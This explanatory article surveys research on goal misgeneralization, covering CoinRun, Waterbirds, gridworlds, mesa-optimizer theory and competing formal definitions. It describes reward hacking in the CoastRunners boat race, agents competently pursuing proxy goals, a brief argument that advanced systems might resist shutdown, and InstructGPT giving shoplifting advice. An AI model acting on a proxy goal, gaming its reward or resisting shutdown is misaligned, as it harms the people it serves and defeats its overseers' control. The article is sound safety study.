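# Laboratory demonstrations of goal misgeneralization and proxy goals

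## Reward, training and the difference between a wrong reward and a wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a machine-learning system that learned from correct feedback stays competent in unfamiliar situations but acts as if pursuing a goal its designers did not intend. In the best-known example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on video game levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand end, and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end as skilfully as before.

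The intended goal was to get the coin. Running right was a proxy goal, a different goal whose pursuit earns nearly the same reward in training (here exactly the same) but not in some new situations. Researchers produce such cases on purpose, mostly in small games, because the same thing could happen where more is at stake. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, point to the most capable current AI systems, which companies train in several stages, some meant to shape the values the system acts on.

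### How reward shapes a policy

Most of the early experiments use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step, an agent, here a program that controls a game character, receives an observation of its environment's current state and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. One run from start to finish is an episode. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the coin game CoinRun. Its state is the level and everything in it, and its actions are moves such as jumping or stepping sideways. The only reward is a fixed positive amount for taking the coin. An episode ends when the character dies, takes the coin or uses up 1,000 steps.

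The trained rule that maps observations to actions is the policy. In these experiments it is a neural network, a formula with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights so as to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Cobbe and colleagues set it at 0.999 because a good CoinRun player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. A coin taken at the 50th step keeps about 95 percent of its value, and one taken at the 500th keeps about 61 percent, so quick routes yield more reward but distant coins are still worth reaching.

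During training, reward changes the policy's weights so that behavior that led to more reward becomes more likely. The CoinRun policy takes in pixels and outputs moves, and deleting the reward function after training would not change those moves. Textbooks often describe the agent's goal as maximizing reward, which is a fair description of the problem the training method has to solve but only a hypothesis about the finished policy.

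There is a practical difficulty in all this. A coin at the end of three hundred steps carries little information about which of the three hundred helped. The simplest methods credit every action with whatever return happened to follow it in that episode, which makes for noisy learning. Actor-critic methods replace that single sample with an estimate of the expected return, in order, as *Deep Dive into Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Biological and Robotic Systems* (2024) explains, to learn from less data and more stably. The actor is the policy. The critic is a second learned function, V, which estimates how much return the agent can expect from a given state onward. After each step the training method can compare what happened with what the critic predicted:

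δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s is the old state and s′ the new one. Suppose the critic values standing in front of a pit at 6 and standing on the far side at 8. The character jumps across. No reward has arrived yet, but δ is 0.999 × 8 − 6, or about 2, so the method makes that jump more likely in similar states. A negative δ would make it less likely. The critic's estimates also move, toward what actually followed.

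Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how far one update can shift the policy. Part of the actor's training signal is the critic's learned estimate of future reward. The critic can learn to value the wrong feature of the screen, and the actor does not necessarily learn to pursue the same one.

### Many levels, one ambiguity

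An agent can also score well by memorizing its training levels. If it always plays the same ten, it can learn a fixed series of jumps for each, and researchers can't tell from its score that it would fail on an eleventh. Cobbe and colleagues built CoinRun to detect this kind of memorization. Its levels are procedurally generated, meaning that a program builds each one from a random number, so researchers have a practically unlimited supply and can keep some for testing. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on unseen levels than on their training levels, and a gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The best agents played a new level in every training episode, around two million in all.

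CoinRun became the first of the 16 games in the Procgen Benchmark, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) presented in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Across the suite, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before the gap between familiar and new levels closed. In one experiment, agents played the same sequence of levels in every episode, moving on only after completing each level. They became competent at the first several levels in most games, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

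Procgen is a serious test of whether skill carries over to new levels, and an agent that passes it has not simply memorized a route. But the training and test levels come from the same generator, and CoinRun's generator always puts the coin at the far right. So "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" require the same behavior in all two million levels. Training on more levels of this sort improves the agent's running and jumping but leaves the goal just as ambiguous.

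### When the data fit more than one rule

The same ambiguity occurs in image classification, where it is easier to count. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Of the 4,795 training images, 4,555 show the bird on the matching background, and only 56 show a waterbird on land. The background is thus spuriously correlated with the type of bird, meaning that it predicts the right answer in the training data but does not make that answer right. A classifier that used only the background would classify 95 percent of those images correctly.

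*Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) reports that the test set balances all combinations of bird and background. This is a distribution shift, a change between the situations met in training and those met afterwards. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard network until it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 atypical ones. Its accuracy on test images averaged 97.3 percent, with each combination weighted by how common it had been in training, but was 60.0 percent on the worst combination. Evidently, a network can classify every exception in its training data correctly without learning the rule that would explain them.

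If the mismatched images are removed from the training set, "look at the bird" and "look at the background" fit every training image equally well. This is underspecification: the training data fit several solutions that behave differently elsewhere. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, found that with ordinary training, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background fell from 74.9 percent to 33.4 percent when these images were removed (their training recipe differed somewhat from the 2019 one). Testing on a random held-back part of the data cannot distinguish the two rules, because the held-back images have the same matching backgrounds. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that only a test that differs systematically from the training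 data can separate the shortcut from the intended rule.

A training setup is underspecified when it can produce models that do equally well on ordinary test data but rely on different things. This is narrower than learning a spurious feature. Sometimes a spurious feature really does improve predictions in training, in which case every well-trained model should use it and fail in the same way. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed that models can also fail in different ways. They repeated training runs in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, changing only the seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices). The resulting models did equally well on ordinary test data but diverged on tests designed to probe what they relied on. The coin game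 is underspecified in this sense. An agent that pursued the coin would have lost no reward in training, so the reward pushed the policy neither toward the intended goal nor away from it. Which goal the agent learns then depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a model and training method to find some solutions rather than others that fit equally well.

Newer networks show signs of this problem too. Roder and Schweighofer also gave the Waterbirds test to Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a general-purpose model that takes images and text, and instructed it to ignore the background. It scored 86.5 percent overall and 70.6 percent on the worst combination of bird and background. Some of that gap may come from birds that are hard to classify on any background, so the result is only suggestive. Still, *SPELUNKA* (2026), which presents a method for finding unanticipated associations in such models, treats spurious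 correlations in them as a continuing problem.

When a misled classifier outputs a wrong label, it is often unclear whether to call that a failure of skill or of aim. An agent produces long sequences of actions, which can show that it is skilled but pursuing the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) accordingly splits safe generalization into two requirements: the policy must act capably in new situations, and it must use its capabilities toward the intended goal.

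### One robot, three failures

Imagine a robot that picks tomatoes in a greenhouse. Its designers want ripe tomatoes in the crate and no unripe ones.

Suppose the designers reward the robot for every gram of fruit that lands in the crate. The robot picks all the fruit, ripe or not, and earns an excellent score. This is reward misspecification, in which the training reward itself favors behavior the designers do not want. The behavior appears without moving the robot to a different greenhouse, and anyone who looks into the crate during training can see it.

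Suppose the reward is now correct, and the robot gains one point for each ripe tomato it picks and loses one for each unripe one. It learns to pick well. Then the owner moves it to a greenhouse with violet lamps, where the camera images look unlike any from training, and the gripper closes on air or gets caught in the strings. This is capability misgeneralization, in which a system stops acting competently at all after a distribution shift.

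A tomato-picking robot can show goal misgeneralization even when its training reward is correct. Tomato plants ripen from the bottom up, so the ripe fruit hung low throughout training. In the next greenhouse, the plants grow downward out of hanging pots, and the ripest fruit is at the top. The robot picks the low, green tomatoes without bruising them and fills the crate. Each one would lose it a point under the training reward, but it is no longer being scored. It has kept its skill but behaves as if its goal were to pick low fruit.

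A wrong reward and a wrong goal can produce the same behavior. If the designers had written "one point for every tomato below knee height", the robot might have behaved identically in both greenhouses. The two failures differ in the score that the training reward would give the new behavior, which is high if the reward was wrong and low if the reward was right but the robot learned the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues make the same distinction, though defining it formally takes further work on what counts as competence and as a goal. The score is easy to check in a laboratory game, because the reward is a short piece of code that can score any level. Designers have to rewrite a wrong reward, but they can keep a correct one provided that training includes some situations in which the low fruit is not the ripe fruit.

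The standard real example of a misspecified reward is a boat race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a game that most people understand to be about finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course, but the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect success in the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 percent more than human players.

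DeepMind (2020) explains the episode as a side effect of reward shaping, which means rewarding intermediate steps to make a distant goal easier to learn. These extra rewards can change which policy is best. They leave the best policy unchanged in one special form, where the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ equals γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some fixed function Φ of the state. Ignoring the discount, a boat would then gain no extra reward by returning to where it started. The targets in the lagoon gave reward on every lap, so circling was the best policy under the reward as given, and a better learner would only have circled more efficiently. The coin agent is the reverse case, because its reward fell as soon as the coin moved.

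### Why a competent failure can do more harm

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) compares the two kinds of generalization failure in a single agent, which had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully through the obstacles and was penalized repeatedly. Its total reward was clearly negative, even though the training reward had been correct throughout. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

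The general argument, which Langosco and colleagues also make, is that a more skilled agent can bring about a wider range of outcomes. An incompetent agent may cause accidents, but a competent one with the wrong goal can steer into states that no agent would reach by accident. Langosco and colleagues extend this argument to highly advanced systems, which might prevent their operators from shutting them down, though experiments with coin games do not test that extension.

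Even the modest version of the claim depends on the environment. A car that brakes at random on a motorway is dangerous even though it pursues no goal. In CoinRun, a character that falls into a pit and one that runs past the coin both score zero. Competence makes matters worse where some outcomes are much worse than inaction and reaching them takes skill. In the greenhouse, for example, a robot that can't grasp the crop leaves it on the plants, but a skilled picker with the wrong goal can ruin a harvest, and it may work through the night before anyone checks the crates.

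## The first toy environments and the idea of a learned objective

By 2017 researchers knew that learned policies often fail in unfamiliar situations. They mostly treated these failures as a single problem, poor robustness, and measured it by how far the score fell. Over the next four years, first in theory and then in experiments, researchers developed the idea that a policy might score badly because it was competently pursuing a different objective.

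### A bridge that moves by one cell

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) presented a set of gridworlds, which are boards of at most ten by ten cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time. The agent learns from a reward, while a hidden performance score measures how well it did what the designers wanted. If the reward and the performance score differ, as in the grid version of the CoastRunners boat race, they call the task a specification problem. If the two are identical and something else makes the task hard, they call it a robustness problem, a category in which they include distribution shift.

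Leike and colleagues test distribution shift with the lava world, where an agent has to cross a bridge over a lake of lava to reach a goal cell. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, each step costs 1, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The agent trains on only one layout. In the test, the bridge is shifted one cell up or down at random. Leike and colleagues kept varied layouts out of training because an agent that had practiced on many bridges would not have needed to generalize very far.

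They trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps per run. An agent that reached the goal in ten steps would score 40. On the shifted boards Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

It is hard to see a wrong goal in this, because an agent that walks into a wall a hundred times isn't showing skill at anything. Saying that the agents that ran at the lava were pursuing the goal "follow the old route" only restates their moves. The design also could not have distinguished an agent heading for the goal from one heading for that particular spot on the board, because the bridge moved and the goal cell did not. Both agents would have needed the new bridge.

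Leike and colleagues suggested that specification problems deserved higher priority than robustness problems. They argued that a faulty reward gives an agent no incentive to correct it, whereas any agent has an incentive to become more robust because it would then collect more reward. This describes training reasonably well, since the reward would have favored crossing the new bridge if the agents had kept learning on the shifted boards. The argument is less convincing for a finished policy. The coin agent had a correct reward, so its failure counts as a robustness problem under the 2017 scheme, yet a more robust version of that agent would only be better at reaching the right-hand wall.

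### The reward an agent seems to be optimizing

A year later Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, came closer to describing a wrong objective. They proposed training a model on a user's feedback to predict what the user wanted, then using its predictions as an agent's reward. They noted that even with a perfect reward model, the agent might not do what the model rewards. They described this mismatch using inverse reinforcement learning, a method for finding a reward function that would explain a given behavior. The reward-result gap is the difference between the reward model and the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the agent's policy, which is the function the agent seems to be optimizing.

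The coin agent shows this gap clearly. Its designers rewarded it for getting the coin, but its behavior suggests a reward for reaching the right-hand end. The clumsy gridworld agent shows the gap too, because a method that treats every action as deliberate would conclude that the agent was being rewarded for pressing against a wall. Leike and colleagues list several causes, including rewards that come too rarely, stalled training, too little exploration and a changed environment. The gap is therefore a sign that behavior doesn't match the reward, but it doesn't distinguish a policy that lacks skill from one that has the wrong aim.

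### An objective inside the policy

The recovered function is the one an agent *seems* to optimize, but the agent may not contain any objective at all. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) addresses this issue. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching. The training method is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. If the network it finds also runs a search, that network is a mesa-optimizer, with "mesa" as the opposite of "meta".

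The paper then distinguishes three objectives. The base objective is the measure used to score the network during training, such as expected return. The mesa-objective is the criterion the network uses in its own search, if it has one. The behavioral objective is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the network's behavior. Arguably everything has a behavioral objective, even a bottle cap (to behave like a bottle cap), but only an optimizer has a mesa-objective.

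Why would training produce a searching network? The authors offer a toy model. Suppose an environment has N different variants, each of which needs its own policy. Training has a total budget P of optimization, measured in bits, and building a network that can do x bits of its own searching uses up f(x) of it. The rest gets spread over the N variants, so each variant receives

(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose, for illustration, that P is 1,000 bits and that learning a search process that adds 10 bits per variant uses 500 of them. With 10 variants, training without search gives each variant 100 bits, and training with search gives only 60. With 100 variants, the figures are 10 and 15, so search gives more. "Risks from Learned Optimization" acknowledges that the model makes many questionable simplifications. Still, the model explains why mesa-optimizers were expected mainly in systems more advanced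 than those of 2019 and trained on more varied tasks.

Their main claim about learned objectives is that training does not choose them directly. If a mesa-optimizer finds the best policy for its own objective, then

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the weights and π_θ for the policy they produce. The base objective scores the policy, and the mesa-objective affects the outcome only through that policy. The mesa-objective is therefore underspecified, like the goal in the coin game. In the paper's example, a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward is for the lamp being on. The timing of the reward shows that it comes from the lamp. But a network that maximizes button presses behaves the same way as one that maximizes lamplight, so both earn the same reward.

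Their hypothetical example is a maze in which every door is red during training and the agent gains a point for reaching a door, so the objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent might navigate expertly to the red objects, which would mean that its capabilities had generalized but its objective had not.

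Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish ways in which a proxy can come to match the base objective. A cleaning robot might maximize how often it sweeps a dusty floor. In training, this cleans the floor as a side effect, but given the chance the robot would scatter the dust and sweep it up again. Another robot might maximize the dust in its vacuum cleaner. It would clean the floor as long as that was the easiest way to get dust, but would vacuum the soil out of a potted plant if that was easier.

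All of this was a hypothesis. The authors gave theoretical considerations rather than examples, and wrote that the systems of the day did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers. They also acknowledged that mesa-optimizers would be hard to identify, since researchers could see little of what networks compute and had no precise general definition of an optimizer. They were also unsure whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. This matters for the experiments that followed because an agent can go competently to the wrong place whether or not it searches.

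### Two axes instead of one

Two months after the paper appeared, its co-author Mikulik published an idea that had not fit naturally into it. His *2-D Robustness* (2019) proposed replacing the single scale of robustness with two axes, roughly capabilities and alignment. On a single scale, what researchers now call capability misgeneralization and goal misgeneralization both count as lower robustness, and more robustness is always better. With two axes, robust capabilities are good only if the objective is equally robust. Mikulik suggested that, for some systems, people might prefer total confusion in new situations to competent pursuit of the wrong objective.

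Mikulik admitted that he had no obvious way to measure either axis. A reader suggested measuring capability by inferring a reward function from the system's behavior in the new situation, training a fresh system on that reward, and counting the training steps it needs to do as well as the original. The fresh system should need few steps to match an agent that had merely broken. But the method depends on inferring the right reward function, which was already the weak point of the reward-result gap.

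In later comments on *2-D Robustness*, one reader pressed this difficulty by asking whether every failure of capability is also a failure of objective, since some objective can rationalize any behavior. Another reader replied with the example of a robot that plans by search, using a reward its designers wrote by hand. In a hard new setting, the search is too weak to find a good plan, so the robot does badly by the reward it is trying to maximize. Someone who assumed the robot plans perfectly and inferred its reward from its movements would get the wrong answer. The second reader conceded that behavior alone does not settle the question without further assumptions, but pointed out that people usually have other evidence and can run more experiments on the system. This seems right, so a convincing demonstration needs a test in which the agent does something difficult in pursuit of an objective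 that someone named in advance.

### Two experiments on paper

In September 2019 Evan Hubinger and Matthew Barnett each described such a test, and neither built it. Hubinger had already listed possible studies in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, among them a search for proxies that a model pursues competently in new situations at the expense of the true reward. The one he most wanted someone to run began with small mazes, each with a green arrow marking the end. The test would be a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. An agent might fail to navigate it at all, or find its way to the end, or find its way to the arrow. Since the training reward was for reaching the end, the last of these would be the wrong objective competently pursued. (One reader of the proposal could not tell whether the exit or the arrow was the intended goal, which is roughly the position the agent would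 be in.)

Hubinger thought that systems of the time could show this failure, though he called the assumption questionable. He expected models to favor proxies that were easy to optimize and simple to specify in terms of the model's input. He also expected floor-sweeping proxies to appear before dust-collecting ones, which he thought required more planning. He believed the network would have to search internally to have an objective that could fail to generalize. In his earlier list, he had guessed that researchers might need to build an optimization step into the network. A critic replied that learned heuristics could carry over to new situations without search, and that the agent would more likely than not fail completely in the larger maze.

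Hubinger also worried that the result could be trivial. If researchers construct two rewards that are exactly equal in training, nobody should be surprised when a model generalizes according to the one they didn't intend. He therefore wanted a fairly natural environment with many proxies.

Barnett's proposal avoids exact equality. An agent moves through a maze of keys and chests, picking up any key it touches. Entering a chest's cell with a key opens the chest and uses up both. The only reward is for opening chests, and the number opened can't exceed the number of keys or the number of chests. In training, keys are much scarcer than chests, so the number of keys sets the limit. With three keys and ten chests, an agent that looks for keys will nearly always run into a chest on the way to the next key. The test reverses the proportions, with ten keys and three chests, so seven of the keys are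 worthless.

Barnett predicted that the agent would learn to collect as many keys as possible, and would keep doing so in the test while earning little reward. He wanted to use a much larger maze than any in training to show that the agent was still competent. He also proposed comparing it with two hand-written agents, one that collected keys optimally and one that opened chests optimally. If the trained agent behaved more like the key collector, that would be strong evidence that it had learned the proxy. A commenter expected the result to depend on how much of the maze the agent could see. An agent that saw the whole maze could learn to go to the nearest key and then the nearest chest, which works in both training and the test. An agent that saw only the cells around it would probably keep picking up whatever keys it came across.

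Other readers asked why the demonstration had to involve a mesa-optimizer. The argument for risk requires only that capabilities generalize and the objective does not, and key collecting would show this even if the policy was too simple to count as a search.

### From objective robustness to goal misgeneralization

The 2021 experiments by Langosco, Koch and colleagues took this behavioral approach. They built Barnett's keys and chests, adapted Hubinger's maze, and also used the coin game. They found agents that gathered surplus keys or went to where the reward used to be. Their networks had no built-in search procedure, so Hubinger's guess that one might be necessary was wrong. The coin game also partly answers his worry about triviality, because Cobbe and colleagues had put the coin at the far right for other reasons, years before anyone used the game to test for a wrong goal.

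The 2021 preprint called the phenomenon an "objective robustness failure". *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a conference presentation of the work by Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, used the same term. "Inner alignment failure", the phrase in Hubinger's proposal, fit poorly because the 2019 paper had defined inner alignment as a match between the base objective and a mesa-objective, and a network without internal search has no mesa-objective. Rohin Shah then proposed "goal misgeneralization". The 2022 published version used that name, as did a paper by Shah and colleagues that year.

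The preprint did not claim to demonstrate a learned optimizer. It defined an agent's objective behaviorally, as the goal an observer would attribute to the agent to make sense of what it does. It said its experiments showed that such failures exist but did not prove that they would occur in problems of practical interest. The caution about learned optimizers was sensible, because the coin agent could behave as it did by moving right whenever possible and jumping when something was in the way, which requires no search.

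## When a failure counts as goal misgeneralization

An observer can attribute a goal to almost anything, so the 2021 preprint's behavioral definition was too loose. Two groups tightened it in different ways in 2022. Langosco and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if a goal explains the behavior better than a simple mechanism does. Shah and colleagues require that the system does some other task well and that it could have achieved the intended goal.

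### When a goal is a good explanation

Both definitions draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The alternative is the physical stance, which predicts behavior from physical laws and what the thing is made of. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola a falling stone follows, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "keep the room near the set temperature" is about as simple a description as "if it is too cold, start heating". The Go program AlphaGo contains a network that plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be a long list of apparently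 arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal.

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function it optimizes. An observer who starts undecided between the two can then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to work out how likely a given system is to be an agent.

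They tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. Each possible device was a table of reactions that gave a move for every combination of the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it. Each possible agent headed for one balloon, with occasional mistakes. A triangle that ran in circles was classified as a device, and one that went straight to a balloon was classified as an agent. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away was also classified as an agent, because no simple table of reactions would have got it there.

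A triangle that followed the walls was classified as a device. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" accounts for everything it did, although an onlooker might say that it wanted to avoid walls. The same reasoning makes it harder to say that the coin agent has a goal, because a similarly simple rule describes its behavior fairly well.

### The agent mixture and the device mixture

Langosco and colleagues built their formal definition on this method. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what a policy observed and did in one episode. The agent mixture is the probability of that trajectory if some goal-directed agent produced it, averaged over the rewards R that the agent might be pursuing:

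p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

The device mixture does the same for unoptimized policies d:

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The weights η are priors that describe how plausible the observer finds each reward or device before seeing any behavior. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if, in the new environment, its reward is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over the trajectories it produces. The observer can also infer which goal the policy seems to be pursuing, because the probability of each reward R after seeing the trajectory is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R).

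They tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, where each candidate goal was to reach one of the accessible squares. They assumed that an agent makes a best move toward its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and averaged over all values of ε from 0 to 1. The devices were reaction tables like those of Orseau and colleagues. All rewards had equal prior weight, as did all devices.

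The results are negative logarithms of probabilities, so a lower number means a better explanation. A difference of 1 means the trajectory is about 2.7 times as probable under the explanation with the lower number.

| Behavior | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, policy reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, policy goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
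| Start moved, policy wanders | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, policy reaches it | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the policy that goes to the old place, the agent explanation leads by 15.9, which makes the trajectory about eight million times as probable as the device explanation does. The evidence that the successful policies are agents is just as strong, so the low reward is needed to show that this policy has the wrong goal. The wandering policy also gets a low reward, but the device explanation leads by 3, so this failure is capability misgeneralization.

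That second verdict is weaker than it appears, because the device explanation did no better than guessing. The wandering policy moved at random for 50 steps, and assigning equal probability to all four moves would give a score of 50 × log 4, or about 69. The device explanation was chosen because the agent explanation scored slightly worse, and the calculation has no third option for behavior that neither explains.

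The test is also limited because the researchers scripted these trajectories instead of taking them from a trained network. They designed the second row to match what their trained maze agents had done. The calculation can sort clear cases correctly, but the test doesn't show that it would classify the coin agent as an agent. For their trained agents, Langosco and colleagues named a plausible proxy goal in each game and acknowledged that other goals might also explain the behavior.

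### Where the calculation becomes difficult

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a useful prior over goals is generally hard. In the gridworld example, a different prior could change the result. Suppose the observer had considered ten million times as many rewards, and none of the extra ones fitted the path to the old goal. Each reward's share of the prior would be ten million times smaller, which would add about 16.1 to the agent figure. This would eliminate the agent explanation's lead of 15.9, and the policy would count as a device even though its behavior was the same.

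The choice of devices also matters. If the observer allows every possible computer program as a device, one of those programs will take a goal as input and plan how to reach it. Orseau and colleagues point out that describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of that program to the description, so the advantage of the agent explanation is limited however long the trajectory is. They accept that the answer depends on the observer and call the resulting probability subjective.

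The second difficulty that Langosco and colleagues acknowledge is computing how an agent pursuing a given reward R would behave. On a small grid, the best move toward each of a few hundred squares is easy to work out. In a video game, a natural approach is to train an agent on R and watch it, but the observer would have to do this for every candidate reward. They also note that some systems, such as groups of agents, do not fit naturally into either category.

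*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses a simpler check. The researchers chose a proxy goal that plays no part in training, and they score each policy on it in levels where it conflicts with the intended goal. They also measure the policy's performance in levels where the two goals agree. A policy that does well on both measures but badly on the intended goal is unlikely to be merely incompetent. In the keys-and-chests game, where a proxy goal is harder to define, the researchers counted the keys the agent was carrying. The agent could reach at most three chests, so carrying more than three keys suggested that it was giving too much priority to collecting them.

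### What the system could have done

Shah and colleagues base their definition on two terms rather than on priors, and apply both to a task in a particular setting. A system is capable of the task if developers can tune it to do the task well there more quickly than they could train a system from scratch, for example by rewording its instructions or training it on a small amount of extra data. A system's behavior is consistent with a goal if, without any tuning, it can be viewed as doing the corresponding task well. The behavior may be consistent with several goals at once, and the system need not represent any of them internally.

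Goal misgeneralization then occurs if three things are true in the new setting:

- The system is capable of the intended goal.
- Its behavior is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behavior is consistent with some other goal.

Shah and colleagues chose examples in which the system does nearly as well as possible at some non-trivial task, so that the third condition would not be vacuous.

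Shah and colleagues' definition applies to any learning system, whereas Langosco and colleagues wrote theirs for reinforcement learning. For example, if an image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies on photographs where only the wolves had snow around them, Shah and colleagues are willing to say it has the goal of detecting snow. Their definition is easy to apply, but it stretches the word "goal", since such a classifier only outputs a label.

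Langosco and colleagues' definition does not include the first condition, that the system is capable of the intended goal. Checking this condition for the coin agent would mean training it further on a few levels with the coin moved, and seeing whether it learned to fetch the coin much faster than a new agent would. How much faster it must learn is a matter of judgment, and Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional.

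### A booking that divides the definitions

A toy example from Shah and colleagues illustrates the condition. An assistant learns to book flights from the choices of a user, Alice. It scores each flight as a weighted sum of three features: the cost, the number of stops, and whether the flight is at night. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. Suppose she must choose between a nonstop night flight costing 7 units, a night flight with one stop costing 4, and a day flight with one stop costing 8. With her weights, the flights score −10, −12 and −13, so she takes the nonstop flight.

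An assistant with weights of 1, −5 and 2 would score the same flights at 9, 1 and 3 and make the same choice. But it behaves as if Alice liked expensive night flights, so when the available flights change, it can book the worst one for her. Changing the three weights would fix this, so the assistant is capable of pursuing the intended goal and its failure counts as goal misgeneralization.

Now suppose Alice wants to land at the airport nearest her home. All the nonstop flights in the training examples went there, so the assistant learned to avoid stops. Then an airline starts a nonstop service to a distant airport, and the assistant books it. Alice's reward is low, and over a series of bookings, "avoid stops" would explain the assistant's choices well. If that explanation is better than a mechanical one, this is goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition. Shah and colleagues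 would call it a capability failure, because the assistant has no information about airports, so no choice of weights would make it book by airport.

Their verdict is more useful to someone repairing the assistant. In the first case, more examples of Alice's choices could correct the wrong weights, but in the second, the assistant needs a new feature. The verdict matters less for judging the harm, because Alice still lands at the wrong airport.

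### When the goal is known in advance

Skill and aim are easiest to distinguish when a system has separate parts for each. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a policy that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the outcome of each action and one that predicts the reward for that outcome. Improving the first model would probably reduce capability misgeneralization, but it could make goal misgeneralization worse if the second model is systematically wrong.

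*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) stipulates the agent's goal, as a mathematical treatment can, and formalizes the underspecification of learned goals. It proves that if a proxy goal fits the training situations perfectly but conflicts badly with the intended goal in a new situation, some competent agent will misgeneralize there. That agent can have correct beliefs about everything except what is worth pursuing. The proof does not show how often real training methods would produce such an agent.

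### InstructGPT and the shoplifting question

Both definitions assume that the training reward was correct, which is hard to establish when the reward comes from people's opinions. Shah and colleagues list one such case, InstructGPT, only as a "possible example" of goal misgeneralization. InstructGPT is a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that the company trained to follow instructions.

For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and to rank four to nine of the system's answers to each prompt. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these preferences, then used PPO to train InstructGPT to score well on it. When they asked InstructGPT how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave a paragraph of practical advice. The original GPT-3 had only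 produced a list of similar questions.

Shah and colleagues take the intended goal to be helpful, truthful and harmless answers. They speculate that InstructGPT had trained mostly on innocent questions, for which an informative answer is also harmless. Giving informative answers would then have been a proxy goal that conflicted with the intended goal in a new situation, the shoplifting question. The model could probably have declined to answer. When Ouyang and colleagues instructed it to answer "I have no comment" if it was uncertain, it leaned toward uninformative answers rather than false ones.

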